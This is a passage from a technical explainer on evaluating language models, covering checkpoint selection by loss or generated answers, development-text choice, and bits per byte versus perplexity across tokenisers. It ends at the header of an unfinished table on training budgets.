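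They measured each checkpoint's loss on held-out examples. They also had each checkpoint answer 100 held-out instructions, and a judge model compared its answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. For the final score they used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions that works in the same way. The table gives win rates for six of the 15 checkpoints, in per cent and adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers.

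| Epoch | Development loss | Win rate, 100 held-out instructions | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 27.8 | 22.9 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0 | 28.2 |
| 7 | 1.61 | 45.5 | 29.7 |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8 | 29.8 |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1 | 30.8 |

Development loss was lowest after epoch 2, and that checkpoint won 16.5 per cent of its AlpacaEval comparisons. Kaur and colleagues instead kept the checkpoint from epoch 11, which had the highest win rate on the 100 held-out instructions. It won 29.77 per cent of its AlpacaEval comparisons, although its loss was almost twice as high as the epoch 2 checkpoint's.

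That difference was large enough to change a ranking. They had also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on four samples from older instruction collections, with answers newly written by GPT-4-Turbo, and these models won between 19.6 and 26.0 per cent. With the checkpoint from epoch 11, the new data beat all four. With the one from epoch 2, it would have come last. (Selecting by loss might have hurt the other four as well, so it is unclear what the ranking would have been if all five had used it.)

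The run is much weaker evidence for selecting a checkpoint carefully than for not selecting it by development loss. Almost all of the benefit came from not stopping at epoch 2. The final checkpoint scored 30.8, a point more than the selected one, and every AlpacaEval win rate from epoch 7 onwards was between 28.1 and 30.8. Over the same epochs, the win rates on the 100 held-out instructions ranged from 38.5 to 52.8. A win rate from 100 comparisons has a standard error of about five points, so much of epoch 11's lead was probably luck.

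The judge may also have rewarded answers for sounding like its own rather than for being useful. GPT-4-Turbo wrote both the model's training answers and the answers it was compared against, and then judged the results. After 15 epochs of learning to imitate GPT-4-Turbo, the model may have scored higher than it would have with human readers.

### Loss, generated answers or the last checkpoint

Chang, Zhang and Wu examined the same choice over many runs in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (September 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, mostly on just under 3,000 mathematics examples and sometimes on commonsense questions. The main collection had 75 runs in 24 configurations (combinations of model, task, fine-tuning method and training length), usually with three seeds each. Each run produced 10, 11 or 31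 checkpoints, and the median difference between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

Many papers report improvements smaller than the 3.5-point gap between the best and worst checkpoints, but a researcher can't expect to gain that much by choosing well. The worst checkpoint may be one that nobody would have kept, and chance variation in the test scores also widens the gap.

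Chang and colleagues compared several selection rules with keeping the last checkpoint, to see how much selection can gain. One rule kept the checkpoint with the lowest development loss, and another kept the one that generated the most correct answers to the development questions. A rule they called checkpoint agreement needed no answer key. It found the most common answer to each question across checkpoints, then kept the checkpoint that gave these answers most often. They scored every selected checkpoint on separate test questions.

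The table shows accuracy relative to the last checkpoint, in percentage points.

| Selection rule | Mathematics, 60 runs | Commonsense, 12 runs | Larger mathematics check, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | −0.70 | −0.96 | −0.10 |
| Most correct answers | +0.01 | +0.09 | +0.35 |
| Checkpoint agreement | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.03 |

In the 60 mathematics runs, selecting a checkpoint by correct answers gave 0.71 points more than selecting by loss (95 per cent interval 0.25 to 1.22), and selecting by checkpoint agreement gave 0.85 points more (0.36 to 1.40). Neither rule clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint, which requires no development data. The intervals for the difference from the last checkpoint were −0.33 to 0.35 for correct answers and −0.08 to 0.37 for agreement, so any average benefit is probably small.

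Results varied a lot around the averages. Selecting a checkpoint by correct answers did better than using the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 mathematics configurations and worse in the other 10.

Chang and colleagues planned the mathematics analysis after the runs finished, so they could have made choices that happened to suit the results. For the commonsense experiment, they fixed the procedure before training, used 1,024 development questions and 4,000 test questions, and found the same pattern.

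The commonsense runs also show that selecting by loss can lower one model's score more than another's. The runs covered two models at two LoRA ranks each, giving four configurations. Selecting by loss instead of correct answers lowered the score by 0.19 points in the least affected configuration and 1.43 in the most affected. Switching rules would therefore change the difference between those two scores by 1.24 points. Each configuration had only three runs, so part of this effect may be due to chance.

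The larger mathematics check used 1,024 development questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The first analysis had used about 300 examples, some of them rewordings of the same question. In the larger check, choosing a checkpoint by correct answers rather than by loss gave an advantage of 0.45 points, with an interval from −0.10 to 1.00. Because it covered only four configurations, this result neither confirms nor contradicts the first one.

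When the number of development examples in the 60 mathematics runs rose from 32 to about 300, selection by correct answers improved by 0.32 points, selection by agreement by 0.29, and selection by loss by only 0.05. Selection by loss probably did badly because loss measures something different from accuracy. If the cause were noisy loss estimates, more examples should have helped.

Selection by loss still gave scores 0.57 to 0.84 points below the last checkpoint's when only every second, third or fourth checkpoint was available, so closely spaced checkpoints did not cause the gap either.

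The last checkpoint may have been hard to beat because the learning rate fell steadily to zero in these runs, so only that checkpoint benefited from the whole decay. The runs were also short, with most lasting about three epochs and the longest nine. Someone who trains at a constant rate, or for so long that the output starts to get worse, has less reason to trust the last checkpoint.

### Choosing and scoring on the same questions

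Some researchers score every checkpoint on the test set and report the best result. In the 75 runs, the best checkpoint on the full test set was 0.97 points more accurate than the last one. Reporting the best checkpoint's score would make it look as if good selection had added almost a point.

Chang and colleagues checked how much of such a gain was real. They split each test set into two random halves, chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this with 200 different splits per run. The selected checkpoint was 1.33 points better than the last on the half used for choosing, but only 0.05 points better on the other half, which is indistinguishable from zero.

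Nearly all of the apparent gain therefore came from the usual bias of selecting the highest score. Checkpoint agreement showed a smaller bias, with a gain of 0.28 points on the half used for choosing and a loss of 0.03 on the other. Although it never used the correct answers, using the questions to choose was enough to inflate the result slightly.

This inflation matters most when it affects only one side of a comparison. *Salute the Classic* reported the best checkpoint score for its large language models but not for its conventional networks. If those best scores came from the test set, the large models had an unmeasured advantage. That advantage may not have been 1.3 points, because BLEU and accuracy fluctuate differently.

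### Where loss is a good guide

Loss works better for choosing between runs with different learning rates or batch sizes. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this on four tasks from customers of their company, Baseten. They had built an automatic evaluation for each task with the customer, and GPT-5.5 graded the models' outputs.

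They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B for one epoch, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. They varied the learning rate and batch size across 224 runs and excluded four runs whose output did not end properly. For each remaining run, they measured the loss on 200 test examples and had the judge grade the model's own answers to the same examples.

Spearman's rank correlation between loss and quality is −1 if a lower loss always goes with a higher quality, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. For runs with the same model, task and fine-tuning method, it ranged from −0.38 for Qwen with full fine-tuning to −0.88 for Qwen with LoRA. The weakest correlations came from two tasks where all eight Qwen runs had nearly the same loss, so there was little to rank. Part of the strong correlation for LoRA may come from runs with clearly unsuitable learning rates,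 since the highest rate was a hundred times the lowest. Avoiding such runs is still the main purpose of a learning-rate search.

O'Neill and colleagues used loss in this way to look for the best learning rates in a larger set of about a thousand runs. The best rate for LoRA was about 0.001 at every size from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, in both model families. For full fine-tuning it was about 0.00003. Using 0.001 for LoRA everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 compared with tuning each case separately, but at 0.003, 38 runs ended with a loss no better than the untrained model's.

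The learning rate of 0.001 is at the top of the range that Lee and colleagues found for LoRA. In this search, O'Neill's team always trained on 5,000 examples for one epoch, with a rank of 64 and an α of 32. For other settings, 0.001 is best treated as a starting point for a search.

Loss predicted quality less well across model families than within them. Among nine models tested before fine-tuning, six from Qwen and three from Llama, lower loss went with better judged quality within each family on all four tasks. Across all nine models the correlation was only −0.35, because on some tasks Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but wrote worse answers. Nine models is a small sample, and fine-tuning might narrow the gap. The families also use different tokenisers, so their losses per token are averages over different units.

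The training data probably made loss look like a better way to choose a checkpoint than it would be with other data. O'Neill and colleagues had a model draft each training answer and revise it until it passed the customer's evaluation, which was later used to assess the fine-tuned models too. A model that imitates such answers closely, and so has a low loss, should score well on that evaluation. Close imitation would help less if the training answers were of mixed quality.

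### Loss and the number of epochs

Loss and quality no longer agreed when O'Neill and colleagues varied the length of training. They did separate runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. In every case the loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose, by 40 to 120 per cent on the harder tasks, while judged quality stayed level or improved up to eight epochs.

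The Instruct-SkillMix run shows this pattern, and the ten-token example suggests why it does not appear when only the learning rate changes. In a one-epoch run, the model sees each example once and has little chance to memorise it, so a lower loss mostly means that the model has learned more. Over several epochs, the model also becomes overconfident, which raises the loss but may hardly affect which token it ranks first.

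Stopping at the lowest loss could still help a model keep its ability to follow explicit instructions, which the loss did not measure. O'Neill and colleagues tested this ability with IFEval, and in about half the cases the score fell as the number of epochs rose. For Qwen3-8B with full fine-tuning on customer support, it dropped from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. The eight-epoch model would suit a customer who needs only the trained task, but the two-epoch model would be better for one who expects to change the instructions later.

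Two models with nearly the same development loss can differ widely on IFEval. In one trial, O'Neill's team trained Qwen3-8B on the support task for eight epochs, once with a decaying learning rate and once with a constant one. The model with the decaying rate had a development loss of 0.14 and an IFEval score of 0.39, while the model with the constant rate had a loss of 0.13 and a score of 0.15. Selecting by loss would have slightly favoured the constant-rate model, although it also did worse on the support task itself.

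Their comparison of two optimisers, AdamW and the newer Muon, had a milder version of the same problem. They kept the run with the lowest loss for each optimiser on each task. The optimisers looked nearly equivalent by loss alone, since Muon's was lower by at most 0.012. Their judged quality was also about equal, but Muon's IFEval score was higher on all four tasks, by 0.09 on average.

These experiments also show that the last checkpoint is a poor choice when the learning rate is too high. Qwen3-8B runs with a constant learning rate of 0.003 ended with losses 1.7 to 5.0 above those of their best checkpoints. That difference is far too large to come only from overconfidence in a few places.

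### Deciding when to stop

Researchers who use early stopping rely on the development score to decide both when to end the run and which checkpoint to keep. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, found with classifiers that a measure can be good for one decision and bad for the other. They trained small networks on 26 tabular data sets and a larger network on two image data sets. For each run, they calculated how far the selected checkpoint's test score fell below the best test score reached during training.

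One of their scores was macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally. The table shows results for networks trained on tabular data with the ordinary loss. Each figure is a percentage of the best score, and only one run in twenty fell short of that score by more than this amount.

| Procedure | Selection by loss | Selection by macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from all checkpoints | 31.2 | 17.1 |
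| Early stopping | 33.5 | 43.4 |

Selecting by the final evaluation score worked better than selecting by loss when every checkpoint was available, but worse with early stopping. Apicella and colleagues ended a run after 20 epochs without improvement, and ties did not count. A score based on right and wrong answers can stay the same for many epochs while the underlying probabilities slowly improve, whereas the loss reflects every small change. A possible example from translation is Sennrich and Zhang's neural baseline, whose training may have ended because its BLEU score stayed at zero.

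The image results support the explanation that a few confident mistakes can dominate the loss. Apicella and colleagues also selected checkpoints with C-Loss, which caps the penalty for any single mistake. For networks trained with the ordinary loss, the same kind of shortfall in accuracy was 18.3 per cent when checkpoints were selected by ordinary loss, 1.6 per cent by C-Loss and 1.8 per cent by accuracy.

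The first version of the study, which used only tabular data, recommended selecting by loss rather than accuracy. The expanded version found no measure that was best in all cases. None of the networks generated text, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the effects would be in a language model.

### Which text the loss is measured on

Researchers who train language models from scratch rely more on loss, because a small or half-trained model may score barely above chance on benchmarks. Two studies from 2026 compared loss with benchmark scores at this stage.

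In Chen and colleagues' experiments with repeated text, all seven models trained with altered text or prediction targets had a lower loss than the baseline and a higher average accuracy on five benchmarks (41.2 to 43.3 per cent, compared with 41.0). Ranking the models by loss gave only loosely the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. The most accurate model had the fourth-lowest loss.

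This is weak support for loss, because guessing would score about 40 per cent on those benchmarks. Much of the variation comes from one benchmark, COPA, which tests whether a model can choose the likelier cause or effect. The baseline scored 50 per cent on COPA and the best model scored 60. Without COPA, one of the seven models falls slightly below the baseline.

The other study, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026), found that the choice of development text can matter more than whether one uses loss at all. The Russian company Yandex trained a language model with 80 billion weights. To choose the learning rate and batch size, the team trained many smaller models, measured their loss on held-out documents from the training data, and extrapolated to the full size.

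The team tested the predicted batch size with two runs of two trillion tokens each. Halving it and adjusting the learning rate to match raised the average benchmark score from 63.98 to 64.44 per cent, which should not have happened if the prediction was close to the best. The smaller batch did significantly better on ten benchmarks and worse on one, with no clear difference on 48. Chance alone would produce about three significant differences, so the improvement was probably real.

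The team then ranked models by loss and by average benchmark score and compared the rankings. When the team measured loss on held-out training documents, the agreement was 42 per cent. If that figure is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, it is slightly below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Agreement rose to 93 per cent with text from benchmarks, 94 per cent with selected code and 87 per cent with selected web pages.

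A likely reason is that a large training collection contains a lot of text that has little to do with the benchmarks. A model can lower its average loss by getting better at predicting advertisements or lists of links, for example, without getting better at mathematics. Measuring loss on text that resembles the benchmark tasks excludes most of this irrelevant text.

The figures above 90 per cent are probably somewhat too high. The Alice AI Team picked the code because its loss agreed with programming benchmarks, so some of the agreement may be due to chance and specific to the models tested. The team also ranked different models rather than checkpoints from one run, and a development text that ranks different models well may not show when a single model has trained for long enough.

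With the original development text, the formula predicted a learning rate of 0.00051 for the final model. The predictions from several of the better texts averaged 0.00082, with a standard deviation of 0.00021. Two teams with the same models and formula could therefore have trained at quite different rates because they had measured the loss on different documents.

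## Perplexity and bits per byte across different tokenisers

Loss per token and its exponential, perplexity, depend on how many tokens the tokeniser splits the text into, so comparing them across models with different tokenisers is unfair even when the documents are the same.

Suppose two models score the same 1,000-byte text, and their losses are measured in nats, the unit that natural logarithms produce. A byte is the unit in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three.

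| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Perplexity | 20.1 | 36.6 |
| Total loss (nats) | 750 | 720 |
| Bits per byte | 1.08 | 1.04 |

Model A has the lower perplexity, but model B gives the whole text a probability about ten trillion times as high. B's tokens average five bytes and A's average four, so each of B's tokens is harder to predict, but there are fewer of them. The two models would give the text the same probability if B's loss were 3.75 nats per token, which is a perplexity of 42.5. Ranking the models by perplexity would therefore be wrong whenever B's perplexity was above A's 20.1 but below 42.5.

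### Converting to bits per byte

The last row of the table divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every tokeniser. Dividing by ln 2 as well converts nats to bits. For a text of N tokens and K bytes,

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{L_{\text{total}}}{K\ln 2}=\frac{N}{K}\times\frac{L_{\text{total}}}{N\ln 2}$$

The first factor on the right is the number of tokens per byte, and the second is the number of bits per token. This gives 0.25 × 4.33 = 1.08 bits per byte for A and 0.20 × 5.19 = 1.04 for B.

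Two models with the same bits per byte can have very different perplexities. Dolga, Maystre and colleagues (2025), in *From Characters to Tokens*, trained one model that predicted single characters and another that predicted ordinary tokens of about four characters. Both scored 1.16 bits per byte, but their perplexities would have been roughly 2.2 per character and 27 per token.

The total loss can also be divided by units other than bytes. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* converts it back into a perplexity, using one model's token count for both. With A's 250 tokens, B's loss becomes 2.88 nats per token and its perplexity 17.8, against A's 20.1. Dividing by words or characters would also work, provided they are counted from the text rather than the tokeniser's output. All these conversions give the same ranking because each divides both models' total losses by the same count.

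### Other ways to spell the same text

That total leaves out part of the probability, because several token sequences can spell the same text. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary containing a, b, c, ab, ca and cab. The string "cab" can be a single token, ca followed by b, c followed by ab, or three separate letters. The tokeniser always produces the same one of these segmentations, but the model gives some probability to all four. Its probability for the text x is the sum over every token sequence s that spells it:

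$$P(x)=\sum_{s\,\text{spells}\,x}P(s)$$

If the standard segmentation of a string has probability 0.0100 and the other three add a total of 0.0004, counting all four lowers the loss from 6.64 bits to 6.59. Scoring only the standard segmentation therefore gives a lower bound on the string's probability and an upper bound on its loss.

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argued that researchers should report the probability of a text summed over all its possible tokenisations. The number of tokenisations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so they estimated the sum from 128 tokenisations of each document. They trained an English and a German model on news and calculated perplexity per word.

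On English news, counting the other segmentations lowered perplexity only from 22.62 to 22.56. The effect was larger on text unlike the training data. Perplexity fell by 1.9 per cent on abstracts of scientific papers, from 179.20 to 175.87, and by 0.9 per cent on German web pages. Some of the sampling methods gave poor estimates. One put the perplexity of the German web pages at 206.89, although the standard segmentation alone gave 194.02. The higher figure must be an estimation error, because adding the probabilities of other segmentations can't raise perplexity.

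Cao and Rimell also found that models recognise a repeated word mainly by its tokens. When a word reappeared in an abstract with the same segmentation, its average loss fell from 9.94 to 3.97. The average loss was 14.93 for words that reappeared with a different segmentation. This helps explain why models assign so little probability to unusual segmentations.

Chirkova and colleagues measured the gap for GPT-2 and BLOOM, two openly available models, in bits per character. It was usually below 0.5 per cent. The largest gap was 2.0 per cent, for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches, but on the same speeches BLOOM's was only 0.2 per cent. An uneven gap like this could change a ranking between two close models. Here BLOOM was well ahead either way. (Cao and Rimell's 1.9 per cent is not on the same scale, because it is a fall in perplexity. As a share of the loss, it is only about 0.4 per cent.)

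These measurements may be too low. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) summed the probabilities of up to 1,000 different nonstandard segmentations, which gives a lower bound on the true sum. A common sampling method gave an estimate below this bound in 52 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task. However, Chirkova's team used a different sampling method, which was accurate on short sentences where they could calculate the sum exactly. Pohl and colleagues also found that the standard segmentation held most of the probability.

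A model trained only on standard segmentations wastes any probability it gives to others. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) ruled out the nonstandard segmentations and redistributed their probability, which lowered the loss of six GPT-2 and Llama 3 models by at most about 1 per cent. For the smallest GPT-2, one version of the correction saved 1.9 bits per text. This implies that only about 27 per cent of the texts this model would generate, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens, use the standard segmentation throughout; a single deviation in a long text is enough to exclude it.

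The gap can be much larger for models trained on randomly varied segmentations. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) explains that such a model has to divide each text's probability among many token sequences, so a score based on one of them overstates its loss. For ordinary models, the gap is too small to reverse a lead of 4 per cent like model B's, but it could reverse a lead of less than 1 per cent on unusual text.

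### A head start before any training

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) argue in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* that bits per byte is not independent of the tokeniser, although many researchers say it is. They quote eight publications that call it independent or rely on it for fair comparisons.

Their test uses models that have learned nothing. With modern methods of setting the starting weights, an untrained model gives nearly the same probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens, each token costs log₂ V bits, and the score is

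$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{N}{K}\times\log_2 V$$

If the measure did not depend on the tokeniser, all untrained models would get the same score. Schaeffer and Koyejo trained byte-pair-encoding (BPE) tokenisers with many vocabulary sizes on English web pages and counted the tokens in held-out pages. The table gives the bytes per token for three of these sizes, calculated from their results.

| Vocabulary | Bytes per token | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
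|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 4.5 | 14.6 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 5.1 | 20.0 | 3.93 |

A vocabulary of 24,114 gives the lowest score. Up to that size, new entries make the average token much longer. Beyond it, a million more entries add only about half a byte to the average token, but each token takes one more bit to encode every time the vocabulary doubles.

The best size also depends on the text. It was 504 for Hindi, 8,271 for program code, 26,977 for French and 117,360 for Russian. For Chinese, the score was lowest near the end of the range, at about a million tokens.

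The tokenising algorithm also affects bits per byte. Unlike standard BPE, a variant called SuperBPE can merge across the spaces between words, so a common phrase can become a single token. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared published tokenisers of both kinds with vocabularies of 200,000. An untrained model has the same loss per token with either, but SuperBPE produces about 50 fewer tokens per 1,000 bytes, so its untrained model scores better by 0.88 bits per byte.

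This head start comes from the data used to build the vocabulary. BPE turns frequent sequences into tokens, so even a model that picks tokens at random will produce common English words more often than one that picks bytes at random. A tokeniser that cut text into fixed-length blocks would gain nothing from data, and its untrained models would score 8 bits per byte whatever the block length.

The test shows that the tokeniser contributes to bits per byte, but not how much of the initial advantage remains after training. Most of it probably disappears. Schaeffer and Koyejo also examined a set of trained models, in which all but one tokeniser gave a held-out score below 0.75 bits per byte. Untrained SuperBPE's 0.88-bit advantage is larger than those scores, so it could not carry over in full.

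### Weak correlations with benchmark scores

Schaeffer and Koyejo then tested whether a lower score at least accompanies better performance on tasks. They used TokEval, a collection that includes models with the same layers and training documents but 85 different tokenisers. For each of four benchmarks, they measured bits per byte on that benchmark's problems and reference answers. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence more probability than an ungrammatical one, GSM8K contains school mathematics, and the other two test programming.

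Lower bits per byte should go with higher accuracy, so a useful measure should have a strongly negative correlation with the scores. Noise in the scores limits how strong the correlation can be, and the last column gives an estimate of that limit.

| Benchmark | Correlation | Strongest possible given the noise |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | +0.02 | 0.90 |
| MBPP | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | −0.28 | 0.77 |
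| GSM8K | −0.30 | 0.66 |

Every correlation is less than half the size that noise would allow. BLiMP, which has the least noisy scores, shows no relationship at all.

*Objective vs. Search* (Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel, 2026) compared four ways of building a vocabulary. Two merge short tokens into longer ones, and the other two start with a large vocabulary and remove the least useful tokens. Merging gave lower bits per byte in most settings, but neither approach was consistently better on BLiMP.

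Bits per byte can still help predict task performance despite these results. Loss per character or byte tracks benchmark scores in collections of models that differ greatly in size and training data, but the TokEval models were alike in nearly everything except the tokeniser, so there were few real differences in ability to detect.

The choice of text matters as well. Tomasz Limisiewicz, a co-author of one of the papers they criticise, replied that bits per byte belongs on held-out training text, where it is "a good early signal". When Schaeffer and Koyejo tried this, its rank correlation with GSM8K was −0.65, close to the limit in the table. On the GSM8K problems themselves, the rank correlation for the same tokenisers was only −0.22. (The Alice AI Team had found the reverse, with text from benchmarks ranking models much better than held-out training documents.)

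Schaeffer and Koyejo are not persuaded, because the relationship changes with the text. On multilingual text, the tokenisers with worse bits per byte scored better on BLiMP and MBPP. This is a fair objection to using one held-out loss as a general measure of ability. But whatever its cause, a correlation of −0.65 would still help someone choose a tokeniser for a mathematics model.

### What the cost of an answer includes

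One reason for the weak correlations is that bits per byte charges for things that a benchmark ignores. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the cost of a correct answer into three parts:

$$-\log p(\text{answer})=-\log P(F)-\log P(c\mid F)-\log P(y\mid c,F)$$

F is the event that the model gives one of the offered options, c is the correct option, and y is the exact wording of the answer. The three terms are called format, decision and rendering. Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on how the model divides its probability among the options, which affects the decision term.

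Suppose one model gives the four offered answers a combined probability of 1/16. The correct answer gets 30 per cent of that share and a wrong one gets 40. The format costs 4 bits and the decision 1.7, so the total is 5.7 bits, and the model chooses the wrong answer. A second model gives the four answers only 1/256, but 60 per cent of it goes to the correct one. It pays 8 bits for format and 0.7 for the decision. The second model chooses correctly although its answer costs 3 bits more. (Rendering costs nothing here because each option has only one wording. It matters for tasks such as programming, where many different programs can pass the same tests.)

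Schaeffer and Koyejo measured the split in 49 trained models from TokEval and TokSuite, another set of models with different tokenisers. They scored the models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, once by the letter of the correct option and once by its text. When one tokeniser's score was one bit per byte higher than another's, the decision term accounted for less than half a bit of the difference on average. This was true in all sixteen combinations of model set, benchmark and scoring method.

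Half of those combinations are weak evidence, because every model was at chance when it had to answer with a letter, so there was hardly any difference in the decision term to find. In the results for answer text, which are better evidence, the decision term accounted for between 0.03 and 0.46 of each bit.

The decision term alone can predict accuracy better than the full loss on the answer. Among the TokEval models, its rank correlation with accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was −0.89, compared with −0.37 for the full loss. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, the correlations were −0.94 and −0.81. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, the decision term was no better than the full loss.

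### Subtracting a simple reference model

Some researchers try to remove the tokeniser's contribution by subtracting it. In 2020, Roh and colleagues proposed a measure that compares each model with a unigram model, which ignores context and gives every token its overall frequency u. The unigram-normalised loss is

$$L_u=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}-\log\frac{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{u(y_t)}$$

This is the model's loss per token minus the unigram model's. It equals the difference between their scores in nats per byte, multiplied by the number of bytes per token, so it again depends on the token count.

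Subtracting the unigram loss from a model's loss per token can reverse a ranking by bits per byte. Suppose that a text is 250 tokens long with model A's tokeniser and 200 with model B's, and that the unigram loss is 7.0 nats per token for A and 7.3 for B. A then scores 3.0 − 7.0 = −4.0 and B scores 3.6 − 7.3 = −3.7. Lower is better, so A ranks first, although B gives the text a higher probability. The unigram loss for the whole text is only 1,460 nats with B's tokeniser, against 1,750 with A's, so B has less room to improve on it.

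Tao and colleagues used this loss in 2024 to predict the best vocabulary size for a model. To support using it, they reported a correlation of 0.989 between the loss and bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 points off the published plot and found that the correlation came from differences in model size, since larger models do better on both measures. Among models of the same size, the correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.48. After they subtracted each size's average, the correlation across all the points was 0.057.

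The best vocabulary size also depended on the measure. At every model size, bits per character was best with the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 tokens, while the normalised loss was best somewhere between 10,240 and 48,128.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also found a units error in the code that Tao and colleagues released. Using the actual token counts lowered the predicted best vocabulary size for one model from about 35,000 to about 20,000. Neither number is reliable, because the formula fits the data almost equally well with a best size anywhere from 10,000 to 64,000.

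### Why no metric does everything

One might hope for a better metric that avoids all these problems. Schaeffer and Koyejo proved that no metric can have all three of the following properties:

- **Truth scores best.** With a given tokeniser, a model that predicts the true probabilities of texts gets a better expected score than any other model.
- **Same predictions, same score.** Two models that give every text the same probability tie, even if they divide the texts into different tokens.
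- **Untrained models tie.** Models that have learned nothing get the same score with every tokeniser.

For example, there are four possible texts of two letters when each letter is a or b. With a vocabulary of just a and b, an untrained model gives each text a probability of 1/4. Adding the token aa to the vocabulary changes these probabilities to 1/3 for the text aa and 1/9 for each of the other three. Scaling them to add to one gives 1/2 for aa and 1/6 for each of the others.

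Suppose that the texts occur with those last probabilities. Someone could train a model with the two-token vocabulary to predict them exactly. If the true probabilities get the best score, this trained model must score better than the untrained model with the same vocabulary. If identical predictions get the same score, it must also tie with the untrained model that has the larger vocabulary. The two untrained models therefore do not tie, and the one with the larger vocabulary scores better, at 1.79 bits against 2 for the two-token model.

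The general proof uses the same steps for any two lossless tokenisers whose untrained models make different predictions. It assumes that a model can learn any probability distribution, which a network of limited size may not be able to do.

Bits per byte has the first two properties but does not give untrained models equal scores. The unigram-normalised loss does, if unigram models count as untrained, but it can score models with identical predictions differently.

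### Choosing a metric

Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts a text, and for that purpose untrained models need not tie. Compression software can use a model's probabilities to shorten a file, and the compressed length is almost exactly the total loss in bits. Model B would compress the 1,000-byte text to about 130 bytes and model A to about 135, even if some of B's advantage comes from its vocabulary. Schaeffer and Koyejo agree that bits per byte measures compression well, and object only when researchers use it to answer other questions.

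Researchers comparing two network designs should train both with the same tokeniser if possible. Perplexity is then as good as bits per byte, because both models must predict the same tokens.

Researchers cannot use the same tokeniser for every model when the choice of tokens is part of the design. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, compared models that read single bytes with models that read ordinary tokens. The byte models had lower bits per byte at the same number of weights, but the token models had lower bits per byte at the same training compute. The byte models also used two techniques that the token models did not. Bits per byte puts both types of model on one scale, but researchers still have to decide whether to hold the number of weights or the training compute equal.

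If the models will answer questions, their task scores matter more than any loss. The decision term can help when the options are fixed and accuracy is too noisy to distinguish the models. The unigram-normalised loss suits the narrower question of how much a network has learned beyond the frequencies of its own tokens.

Papers that report perplexity can allow later comparisons by also giving the numbers of bytes and tokens in the test text. A reader who knows that model B has a perplexity of 36.6 and averages five bytes per token can calculate log₂ 36.6 ÷ 5 = 1.04 bits per byte without running the model.

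## How the tokeniser changes training budgets and text-overlap scores

Researchers usually set training budgets, context windows and output limits in tokens, so changing the tokeniser changes how much text each covers. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained fourteen models with different tokenisers on about 100 billion tokens each. That budget covered 100 gigabytes of text for the model that used single bytes as tokens, and 477 gigabytes for the model that used the tokeniser of XGLM, a multilingual model.

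All fourteen models had a context window (the most text a model can take into account at once) of 4,096 tokens. That is 4,096 bytes for the byte model and about 19,500 bytes of average training text for the XGLM version. A benchmark question with a long document attached may therefore fit into the XGLM version's window but not the byte model's.

How much text fits within an output limit also depends on the language. GPT-2's tokeniser uses an average of 1.30 tokens per English word and 4.91 per Farsi word, so a 1,000-token limit ends an English answer after about 770 words and a Farsi answer after about 200. With XGLM's tokeniser, the same limit allows about 735 words of Farsi. A benchmark that caps answers at a fixed number of tokens may therefore cut off one model's answers but not another's.

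Each vocabulary entry also adds weights to the model, with one row in the input layer and usually another in the output layer. The fourteen models follow the design of Llama-3.2-1B, in which each row has 2,048 weights. The byte tokeniser's 259 entries therefore need about one million weights, while XGLM's 256,008 need about 1.05 billion, as many as all the other layers together. Training took three to five days, depending on the vocabulary size.

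### Equal tokens, equal text or equal compute

If a tokeniser averages b bytes per token, a model that trains on D tokens reads bD bytes of text. The usual estimate of the training compute is

$$C\approx 6\,(N+Vd)\,D$$

where N is the number of weights in the layers, V the number of vocabulary entries and d the length of each row. The estimate includes the output table but not the input table, because looking up a row takes almost no computation.

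Suppose that tokeniser A has 32,000 entries and averages 4 bytes per token, and tokeniser B has 256,000 entries and averages 5. Both models have a billion weights in their layers, plus an embedding row of 2,048 numbers for each tokeniser entry. The model with tokeniser A trains on 100 billion tokens, or 400 gigabytes. The table shows the training budget for the model with tokeniser B under three rules.

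| Held equal | B's tokens | B's text | B's compute, relative to A's |
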